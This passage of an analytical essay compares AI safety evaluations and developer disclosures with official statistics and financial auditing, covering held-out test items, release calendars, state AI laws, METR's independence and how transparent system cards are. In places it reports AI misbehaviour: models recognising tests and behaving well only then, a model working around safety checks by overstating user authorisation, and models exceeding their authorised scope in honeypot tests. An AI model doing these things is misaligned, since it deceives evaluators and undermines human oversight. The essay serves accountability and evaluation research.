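The possible effect on a misbehaviour rate is easy to calculate in the worst case. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests, behaves perfectly in all of those, and misbehaves at a rate $r$ in the others. The measured rate is then

$$m=(1-a)\,r$$

A measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 2% if the model recognises half of its tests, and 10% if it recognises nine tenths. (A model could also misbehave *more* when it suspects a test, because it thinks that nothing is at stake.)

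Training can make this worse. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes the behavioural tests may be rewarding it for behaving well, for recognising tests, or for both, and can't tell which from the score. This is close to what Goodhart described, because good behaviour in tests was a useful sign of good behaviour elsewhere until developers began to train for it.

### Should the questions be public?

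SWE-bench Verified's problems were public, so outsiders could check them for faults, but models could also learn the solutions. METR's documentation had a similar effect on a smaller scale. *How to game the METR plot* used just METR's published list of task topics and lengths to criticise the measure and explain how to beat it.

Keeping test questions secret makes cheating harder for the party being tested but easier for the publisher of the results. The panel on *Doing Business* complained that the World Bank had disclosed too little about its data and questionnaires. That secrecy did not protect the ranking from the Bank's own staff. An AI developer that tests its own model and publishes the results has both roles. Someone else needs to hold the private questions, because they give readers little protection against cheating in either role if the developer holds them.

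**Held-out items** are questions that the evaluator keeps private and compares with a public set. The comparison works best if the evaluator decides at random which items to publish, separately for each type and length of task. No type of work would then be entirely public, as RE-Bench is. The public set also has to be fairly large. If a model scored 80% on 34 public items and 70% on 194 private ones, the standard error of the gap would be

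$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{34}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{194}}\approx7.6\text{ points}$$

A gap of 10 points would therefore prove very little. Private questions can also leak during testing, because an evaluator that uses a developer's servers sends the developer every question. Unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions, the evaluator should treat them as no longer private.

With **delayed release**, an evaluator publishes its questions after the scores have served their purpose. Outsiders can then look for faults in the old results, and an evaluator that expects this has a reason to be careful. But new AI models come out within months of each other, so an evaluator that publishes its questions each time will constantly need new ones. Hazardous questions may never be safe to release.

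**Rotating samples** spread that work out. The monthly US household survey of employment interviews people at each address for four months, stops for eight, and then resumes for another four. Its designers wanted to limit the burden on households while still measuring change. A similar scheme would also help evaluators detect leaked test questions. Suppose an evaluator replaces a fifth of its questions in each round and publishes the ones it retires. An older model, built before any of the questions were public, scores 65% on both the retired and the new questions, so the two sets are about equally hard. A newer model scores 85% on the retired questions and 70% on the new ones. Of its 20-point gain on the retired questions, about 5 points are probably real improvement, and the other 15 reflect exposure to the published questions or very similar ones. The evaluator can make this comparison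 only if the older model is still available.

**Random audits** are the best defence against altered records and selective reporting, if the auditor samples from the right list. The police inspectorate started from what the public had reported. The equivalent for an AI test is a log in which software automatically records every run as it starts. If a developer tested 20 versions equally often and reported only one, a single run drawn at random from the log would have a 95% chance of coming from an unreported version. Checking grades takes a bigger sample. If 1% of transcripts have the wrong grade, an auditor who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of reading at least one of them.

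Audits can use a sample. HMIC considered 6,880 reported crimes enough for a statistically robust national figure, though not for comparing police forces. Audits also need to continue. Full Fact's *Police crime figures* reports that the MPs criticised the decision to stop regular external audits in 2007, while the gap with the survey was widening. Inspections of crime recording are now routine again, and HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* commits the inspectorate to more of them in 2025–27.

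The MPs also wanted police commissioners to stop setting targets based on police figures, since people have no reason to game a number that has no consequences. AI developers can't fully follow that advice, because their safety frameworks are supposed to attach consequences to certain results. But they could at least prevent the team that wants to release a model from controlling the test that might stop the release.

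**A second independent measure** is the only one of these remedies that would catch a model behaving well because it recognises the test. Even a secret, fully audited test can look like a test to the model. A developer could compare the misbehaviour rate in its tests with the rate in a random sample of real use, under suitable privacy rules, and publish the ratio over time. As with crime statistics, a drift in the ratio would be more informative than its level. Two benchmarks for the same skill wouldn't be independent enough, because a developer that trains for one probably trains for the other.

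The second measure will have its own problems. In 2022 the Office for Statistics Regulation suspended the Crime Survey's accreditation at the statisticians' request, because of low response rates and a shorter period of data collection (*OSR publishes report on the quality of police recorded crime statistics*). The survey has since regained its accreditation, although the Office for National Statistics reports a response rate of only 48% for the year ending March 2026. Its great advantage over the police figures is that the police have no part in producing it. A sample of real AI use would lack this independence if the developer drew the sample, graded it and decided whether to publish the result.

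## Who decides whether and when a figure is published?

A publisher that controls the timing of its figures can mislead people without changing a single number. Suppose a developer's models cause 10 incidents per million uses in the long run, and the quarterly rate varies at random around that average with a standard deviation of 2. If the developer publishes only in quarters when the rate is below 10, and the variation follows a normal distribution, the published rates will average

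$$10-2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx8.4$$

Every one of those rates would pass an audit. Statistical agencies prevent this by giving up the choice of date.

### Dates fixed in advance

Once an agency has announced a release date, it can't hold a bad figure back for a quiet news day, and users notice if the figure doesn't appear. During the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics missed several release dates. It published the September jobs figures about seven weeks late, and it never published an unemployment rate for October because nobody had interviewed households for the survey. The bureau wasn't hiding bad figures, but because it had announced the dates, users knew exactly which figures were missing.

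Agencies also limit who sees a figure early, because anyone who does could trade on it, prepare excuses or press for changes. British law lets ministers and officials see some statistics up to 24 hours ahead, but the Office for National Statistics ended this for its own releases in July 2017. In the United States, the president normally receives the jobs figures the evening before. About an hour before a strong jobs report in June 2018, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to it, and traders took this as a sign of good numbers. The federal rule at the time barred officials from commenting until an hour after a release. In January 2026, he posted a chart that included some of the figures due out the next morning.

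Keeping ministers' statements out of the release lets people read the figure before they read a politician's interpretation of it. AI developers, by contrast, usually publish the system card and the product announcement on the same day.

Britain also has a regulator that can withdraw a figure's accreditation, as it did with police-recorded crime. This power mainly protects people who use the figures. The regulator can't make a government publish an awkward figure or stop it from dismissing the statistician who produced it.

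### Greece's deficit

Before 2010, Greece's statistical office was part of the finance ministry, so the ministry was assessing its own performance. On 2 October 2009, two days before an election, Greece told Eurostat that it expected a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for the year. On 21 October, a new government raised the estimate to 12.5%. The European Commission blamed the revision on poor methods and an arrangement that left the figures open to political pressure. By April 2010, the estimate was 13.6%, and Eurostat published it with a formal reservation about the quality of the data.

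Greece then made its statistical office, ELSTAT, independent of the ministry. In July 2010, the EU gave Eurostat the power to inspect the accounts of individual government bodies when it had serious doubts about a country's figures. The Commission had asked for stronger powers in 2005, after an earlier revision of Greek figures, but member states had refused. In 2011, the EU added fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for misreporting. It has since fined Spain about €19 million over figures from Valencia, and Austria about €27 million over figures from Salzburg.

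Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the International Monetary Fund, took over ELSTAT in August 2010. In November, he put Greece's 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, partly because ELSTAT now counted several loss-making public enterprises as part of the government. Eurostat then lifted its reservation about the Greek data.

Greek prosecutors charged Georgiou in 2013 with inflating the deficit. Critics said the higher figure had justified harsher austerity, although Greece had received its first rescue loan three months before he took the job. The courts dropped and reopened this case several times before it ended in 2019. In 2017, a court convicted him on a separate charge of breach of duty and gave him a two-year suspended sentence, because he had sent the figure to Eurostat without putting it to a vote of ELSTAT's board. The European code of practice, however, gives the head of a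 statistical office sole responsibility for the content and timing of releases. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that the breach-of-duty proceedings had been unfair, because Greece's highest court had not explained why it refused to refer a question of EU law to the EU's own court.

Eurostat's checks settled whether the figure was sound, but they didn't protect the man who had published it. Any successor could see that publishing a high deficit figure was personally riskier than publishing a low one.

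### The dismissed commissioner

On the morning of 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its July jobs report on schedule, with large downward revisions to May and June. That afternoon, President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said without evidence that the figures were rigged. The law sets the commissioner's term at four years "unless sooner removed", which gave her little protection.

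The release calendar worked, since the figures were public before anyone could object to them. The accusation was implausible, because commissioners see the monthly estimates only after the staff have finished them. Replacing the commissioner is therefore a poor way to change one month's figure, though a new commissioner could do more damage over time by changing methods, budgets or the calendar. Trump's first choice for the job, E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report until the bureau fixed its methods. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September. In January 2026, Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau.

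The bureau has continued to publish bad news. Its final benchmark revision, in February 2026, cut job growth during 2025 by more than two thirds. President Trump was in office for nearly all of that year, and a bureau trying to please him would hardly have chosen to publish such a figure. The large preliminary benchmark revision of September 2025 is weaker evidence of independence, because most of the 12 months it covered fell under President Biden.

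Career officials kept producing the figures under an acting head, and comparison with previously published versions would have revealed any crude tampering. But the United States has no regulator like Britain's, so no official body would be responsible for withdrawing a quality badge if the figures got worse.

The staff who test models inside an AI company have less protection than McEntarfer's colleagues. They work for the executives who decide on the release, there is usually no public calendar, and outsiders may not know which tests they ran. California's new law on advanced AI addresses part of this, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists whistleblower protection among the law's main provisions.

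### What AI developers must publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) dates from September 2025. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has closely resembled SB 53 since the governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

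| | California: SB 53 | EU: Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Published | Safety framework; a transparency report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of the framework and model report, but only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Much as in California |
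| Sent only to authorities | Incident reports; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Full framework, full model report and incident reports | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use; a disclosure statement about the company |
| Deadlines | Transparency report by release; changes to the framework within 30 days; incidents within 15 days | Model report normally by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Transparency report by release; incidents within 72 hours |
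| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The European AI Office can demand information, test models and impose fines | An office in the state's financial regulator receives the reports; the attorney general enforces the act |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. California also makes large developers send their summaries of internal risk every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

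That is the closest any of the three comes to a calendar, and the public doesn't see the result. Public reports follow a product launch, so the developer still controls the date. A model used only inside the company, like Anthropic's Model 2, may never trigger a transparency report. Anthropic wrote about Model 2 in its August Risk Report, but a less forthcoming company could have told only the authorities.

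Under the EU's approach, regulators get much more detail than the public does. This could work well if the AI Office has the staff to read the reports, but other readers will mostly have to assume that it approves of a report if it says nothing. The states require more to be public. If developers redact a published document, California requires them to describe the nature of the redaction, justify it as far as they can, and keep the full text for five years.

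Which events get reported depends on what counts as an incident. The state laws cover certain deaths, injuries and catastrophes. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On a plain reading, a developer probably wouldn't have to report the break-ins by Claude models in 2026, because nobody was hurt and the models weren't trying to deceive Anthropic.

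Even a reportable incident may yield little information. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, New York's form will cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. These details are enough to count incidents but not to calculate a rate or explain the cause.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. This could become the first official statistic on AI incidents. With so few large developers, though, the office may have trouble publishing a useful breakdown without revealing whose incidents they were.

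### Trust, but who verifies?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law. Companies know most about their models, so California lets them design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues see this as a way to avoid the risks of both acting early, which could entrench bad rules, and waiting for proof, which could leave people exposed, because disclosure produces evidence for better rules later.

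They also identify choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. They want more outside evaluation, and they want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. A statistical agency would recognise the problem of detail. If one developer writes a two-page framework and another writes fifty pages, the second gives critics far more statements to check it against, and the law may unintentionally reward the first.

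So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

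In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write test procedures into law, but a weaker objection to audits, since an auditor can check whether a company did what it said, whatever test procedure it used.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a California proposal to station independent auditors inside the leading companies. The EU's code already asks for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but a developer can skip it if the model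 is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

### Can METR be a real check?

Until those audits begin, outside testing in the United States depends mostly on companies volunteering for it, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside each leading developer and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks.

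In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and makes four objections, some stronger than others.

Gyges's first concern is social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended.

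A conflict of interest remains even when a shortage of experts explains it. The usual defense, which is accurate, is that the field is small and that people who have worked at these companies are the best at testing their models. The Carnegie report's own list of contributors illustrates how small the field is. Since working on the report, one member of the writing group has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

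METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction, but it uses large amounts of free tokens, which let it run the companies' models. Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing those companies sell. Tokens used to test the donor's own model seem fairly harmless, like an auditor's free access to a client's ledgers. Tokens for METR's general research and engineering are closer to a gift, since METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less work.

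Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. Without proof, the link is too indirect to show much about any particular finding, although a public auditor would still have to disclose it.

METR's small size is a limitation that is harder to dismiss. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR can investigate a few important questions well, but it can't watch everything, so if it publishes nothing about a subject, that doesn't mean it looked and found nothing.

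The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges ranks this below the others, but it may matter most, because a bank can't make its regulator leave. METR still criticised Anthropic publicly in its review of the February Risk Report, writing that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. This is good evidence that METR will criticise a company that can shut it out, but we don't know what METR would do if a finding threatened a major product launch, because that hasn't visibly happened yet.

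Part of the present dispute is about an auditing role that other people assigned to METR and that it didn't always want. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was an informal pilot.

### The case for evaluators on the inside

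Most outside evaluators see a model only briefly, when it is nearly finished. Anthropic argues in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators working inside the company can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to employees. They can therefore check whether the company keeps its promises as well as how the model scores. This is an important advantage because benchmarks don't measure whether managers ignored a warning.

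Anthropic also set out criteria for evaluators, including independence, which rules out holding shares in the company they assess, and expertise in how tests go wrong. It concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to pay for them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

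That is enough to fix the shortage of staff, but it brings back the problem of money. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. Accenture has more business at stake than METR, which has closer friends at Anthropic. Using both is better than using either alone, provided they reach their conclusions separately.

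Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which sets minimum requirements for access, independence and transparency. Under requirement 5.4, an evaluator must publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities it finds.

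Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, the non-profit evaluator Transluce generally tells the developer about a security flaw first, but normally waits no more than 60 days before telling the public. For flaws in behaviour, such as deception or manipulation, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer at all. The 60-day deadline partly serves the purpose of a release calendar, because the developer can't postpone publication indefinitely by promising a fix.

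The policy also has an exception for binding agreements. If Transluce has signed a non-disclosure agreement to get deeper access, it promises only to follow the spirit of the policy within the agreement's terms. The policy is therefore weakest when the evaluator has the most access. A minimum standard for evaluators can't fully solve this while developers write the contracts, so developers would have to accept minimum terms too.

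### Would company accounts be a better model?

Official statistics are an odd model for a company reporting on itself, because the rules are written for producers with no stake in the result and are meant to keep them that way. In financial reporting, by contrast, a company prepares its own accounts, everyone knows that it wants them to look good, and the law ensures that other people are in a position to object.

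In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened these checks for listed companies. The chief executive and finance chief must certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, and a public board inspects audit firms. The lead audit partner must change every five years, and the audit firm can't sell the client most kinds of consulting. Under related rules, an accountant who used to work for the client can't help audit the period when they worked there.

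Several of these rules address Gyges's objections. The most useful for AI may be a small one about dismissing auditors. A listed company can replace its auditor, but it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any serious recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account of events. Applied to METR or Accenture, this rule would still let an AI company revoke their access, but would discourage it from doing so for a bad reason.

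Auditing has still had many failures. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it, and Enron collapsed the next year. The German payments company Wirecard had clean audits for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. Both companies chose and paid their own auditors, as most companies still do.

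An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the terms auditors work under affect what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the regulator to change the terms for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team check some of their readings. Auditors under the new terms were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

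The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered. Dangerous AI abilities are also harder to measure than chimney emissions. But the scheme would be easy to adapt. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would choose the evaluator. Illinois will let developers commission their own audits, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

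Accounting also has a shared definition of what is being reported, which AI auditors can't yet rely on. Companies with the same sales under the same contracts should record roughly the same revenue, but AI developers with the same test results can describe their risk differently. Each developer judges its risk against thresholds that it wrote itself and can change, sometimes without telling readers. An audit of compliance with such a framework can establish that the developer followed its own rules, but not that those rules were adequate.

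## How do current disclosures by AI developers and evaluators compare?

AI auditors don't yet have a shared definition of what a developer should report, but readers can check any two documents against the same list. The practices of statistical agencies suggest eight points:

- *Parts:* results split into components, with the sample size of each
- *Error:* confidence intervals or standard errors
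- *Version:* the exact model tested, and the settings
- *Earlier models:* results for predecessors on the same test
- *Log:* a dated list of corrections
- *Records:* record-level data
- *Withheld:* a statement of what the publisher left out
- *Review:* scrutiny by somebody outside the organisation

Three of the developers' documents below come from autumn 2026: Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Each company has since announced a newer model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Google presented Gemini 4 Carbon as its strongest model on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

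The other three are from 2025: xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, Meta's card for Llama 4, and the paper on R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. These companies have since released newer models, and Meta has published a Safety & Preparedness Report for one of them, Muse Spark. The three companies' rows therefore describe what they disclosed in 2025 and are a poor guide to what they disclose today.

The scores are based mainly on publishers' summaries, contents lists, change logs and launch announcements. A dash means that these sources don't give a clear answer, not that the answer is "no".

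| | Parts | Error | Version | Earlier models | Log | Records | Withheld | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | – | Partly |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Partly | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | – | Partly |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Partly | – | Partly | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Partly | – | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |
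| Meta, Llama 4 | Partly | – | Partly | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| METR, time horizons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview tests | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Mythos analysis and benchmark site | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | – | – |

METR's row is the fullest, but METR has spent almost two years refining a single indicator, its time horizon, while a system card covers dozens of tests and is published with the product. Anthropic's "no" for records shouldn't count against it either. It received a "no" because its contents list is detailed enough to rule out a data release (the appendices contain interview questions on page 206 and a list of blocked websites on page 210). If the list had been vaguer, the entry would have been a dash.

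### Percentages without counts

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results from a safety test OpenAI built to check whether a model stuck on a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts alongside those percentages. If Astra made 50 independent attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. If it made 1,000, the upper limit would be 0.3%. The improvement over Sol would be real either way, but anyone who plans to run the model a million times needs to know which limit applies. In the announcement, OpenAI also says that Sol ran without the safeguards used in its public version, but not whether Astra did.

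The system card appears to cover the same test on page 24, where it is called a "honeypot", a tempting target that the model is supposed to leave alone. OpenAI expanded this part six days after publishing the card. According to the change log, the card now explains how the honeypot relates to the model's training and which tests staff built only after training had finished. It also includes a warning, absent from the announcement, that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. This matters because a model trained on situations like the test could score 0% there and still misbehave elsewhere.

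Anthropic's card has a similar gap on page 4. The company monitors its staff's use of new models, and it caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic says this happened in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (a completion is one response from the model). That would be fewer than 1,000 cases if Anthropic monitored 10 million completions, or fewer than 100,000 if it monitored a billion.

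The card for Mythos 5.2 gives counts for at least one exercise, quoted by Mowshowitz, in which teams used the model to work on two demanding scientific scenarios. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Readers can see from these numbers that the samples were small and that the first two results rest on participants' opinions of what they could have done, with no group working unaided.

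Even so, Mowshowitz could not tell what result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion. The figures rose, but Anthropic judged that they had not risen enough for the model to reach the company's second biological threshold, which concerns replacing rare experts. Under the STREAM checklist, developers should state what result would change their conclusion, and the sample size is of limited use without that information.

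### One name, two models

In spring 2026, people disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by Epoch AI, an American research group that tracks AI progress, attributes part of the disagreement to two versions of the model sharing one name. Some evaluators had tested an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Both sides could therefore cite accurate results for "Mythos Preview".

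The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Then in May the institute tested what it called a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model). Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the results, in which the newer checkpoint completed one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The article described Mythos as appearing to have gained new capabilities. A reader who knew about the two versions would at least ask whether one model had improved or the institute had tested a different one.

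The institute's counts also let readers estimate the error themselves. With 6 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, and with 3 in 10, anywhere from 11% to 60%. Ten attempts are enough to establish that the model can complete both networks, which is what matters most for a dangerous ability, but too few to show that the second was harder for the model than the first.

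The cross-company columns are the least reliable ones in Anthropic's card. Anthropic discloses on page 12 that figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. Its results for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 can share the same software and settings, but a table comparing Mythos 5.1 with a rival model may combine results from two different harnesses.

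### What the change logs record

Anthropic corrected two of its cards within days of publishing them. It published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April and revised it on 8 April. The changes listed in the card's log include removing a quotation from Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos Preview, and updating findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card two days after publication. According to that card's log, the company replaced the name Mythos with Fable on several charts and corrected an effort setting from "max" to "high", the setting at which the model did best on a test of running a simulated business.

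The September Fable 5.1 card has no corrections log at the front. Perhaps it needed no corrections, or Anthropic hadn't made any yet. Readers can't distinguish either case from a policy of correcting silently, so the card scores "partly", with the partial credit given for Anthropic's good record elsewhere. A log with one dated line, such as "no corrections as of 1 October", would let readers rule out silent corrections.

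The first page of xAI's document gives the date of its last update, 20 August 2025, but doesn't list what changed. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the company may update its model cards "from time-to-time", for example with new evaluations. A careful reader of either document would save a copy, which a dated log of changes would make unnecessary.

### Who outside the company looked?

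Anthropic states that it ran most of the tests in the Fable 5.1 card internally (page 13). METR's contribution takes up about two pages, starting on page 40. OpenAI's card includes outside alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute (page 41) and Apollo Research, a British evaluator (page 43). The institute also tested how easily people can monitor the model (page 70). Google lists independent testing on page 19, and again on page 30 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

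All three score "partly" because these outsiders tested the model on particular points and did not check the rest of the card. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed the card before Fable 5.1's by reading the documents, without testing anything. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card's transparency and verifiability with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and of cards from OpenAI and Google.

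Among the developers, only DeepSeek has a "yes" for review. *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025 after peer review, along with the referees' reports. DeepSeek added details about training data and safety in response to the referees. The paper gives the settings for its main tests, and anyone can download the model and repeat the tests.

But peer review of a paper covers what the paper is about, and this one was about reasoning. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers' tests for dangerous capabilities two months before the *Nature* version appeared. It listed no biological or chemical tests for R1 and more than ten for Claude 4 Opus, over 16 pages of the system card. The eight points concern how well a developer reports the tests it ran, so a developer can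 score well on them without having tested for the dangers that readers most want to know about.

### Records and omissions

METR publishes the results of individual runs behind its time horizons, and outsiders have used them to re-estimate the trend by other methods. It keeps most of the tasks private and says so, which is why its table entries are "partly" for records and "yes" for withheld material. Epoch AI's benchmark site shows error bars and, for tests whose questions aren't secret, logs of the model's individual answers. The developers' documents in the table include nothing comparable, though it would take little effort to provide for tests based on public questions, where neither privacy nor hazard is a serious obstacle.

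The "withheld" column is almost all dashes because publishers seldom list omissions at the front of their documents. Anthropic's five-page table of contents has no heading for omissions. A reader could search all of a 200-page document for a missing result and still not know whether the developer had withheld it or never run the test.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, a team of researchers, mostly at Stanford, has scored AI companies on how open they are about their *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the index's first edition, which checked ten companies against 100 indicators. These cover how a company builds its model, how the model works and how people use it once it is released. A company gets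 one point for each indicator it satisfies, and the best scores that year were between 47 and 54.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies in December 2025. IBM scored highest, with 95. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Meta 31, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that these two companies shared no information about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce those risks. The institute concludes that openness depends on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, because the industry has no common incentive to be open.

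The average was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. That fall is the source of the title, but much of it comes from a change in the list of companies. Nine companies were in both of the last two editions. Five others left after 2024 and four joined in 2025. Averaging the published scores for each group gives:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine companies in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 |
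| Five companies only in 2024 | 62.6 | – |
| Four companies only in 2025 | – | 21.5 |
| **All companies** | **57.9** | **40.7** |

The overall average fell by 17 points, but the average for the nine companies included both times fell by only six. The rest of the decline came from replacing five fairly open companies with four very closed ones. This is the same mix effect as in the earlier violation rates, where the mix of chats and agent tasks changed.

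The changes behind the six-point fall also varied widely. Seven of the nine companies became less open, including Meta (from 60 to 31), OpenAI (49 to 35), Google (47 to 41) and Anthropic (51 to 46). IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, by 16. The median of the nine fell from 55 to 41. The title is therefore right about most large developers, although a 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much their scores changed. The researchers also changed some indicators between editions, creating a series break, so even the nine companies' scores are not strictly comparable.

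The method may affect the scores too. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six. The companies that submitted their own reports averaged 54. The other six averaged 25, with Anthropic scoring highest among them. Companies that submit reports are probably more open to begin with, but they can also point to facts that an outsider would miss, and the scores can't separate the two explanations.

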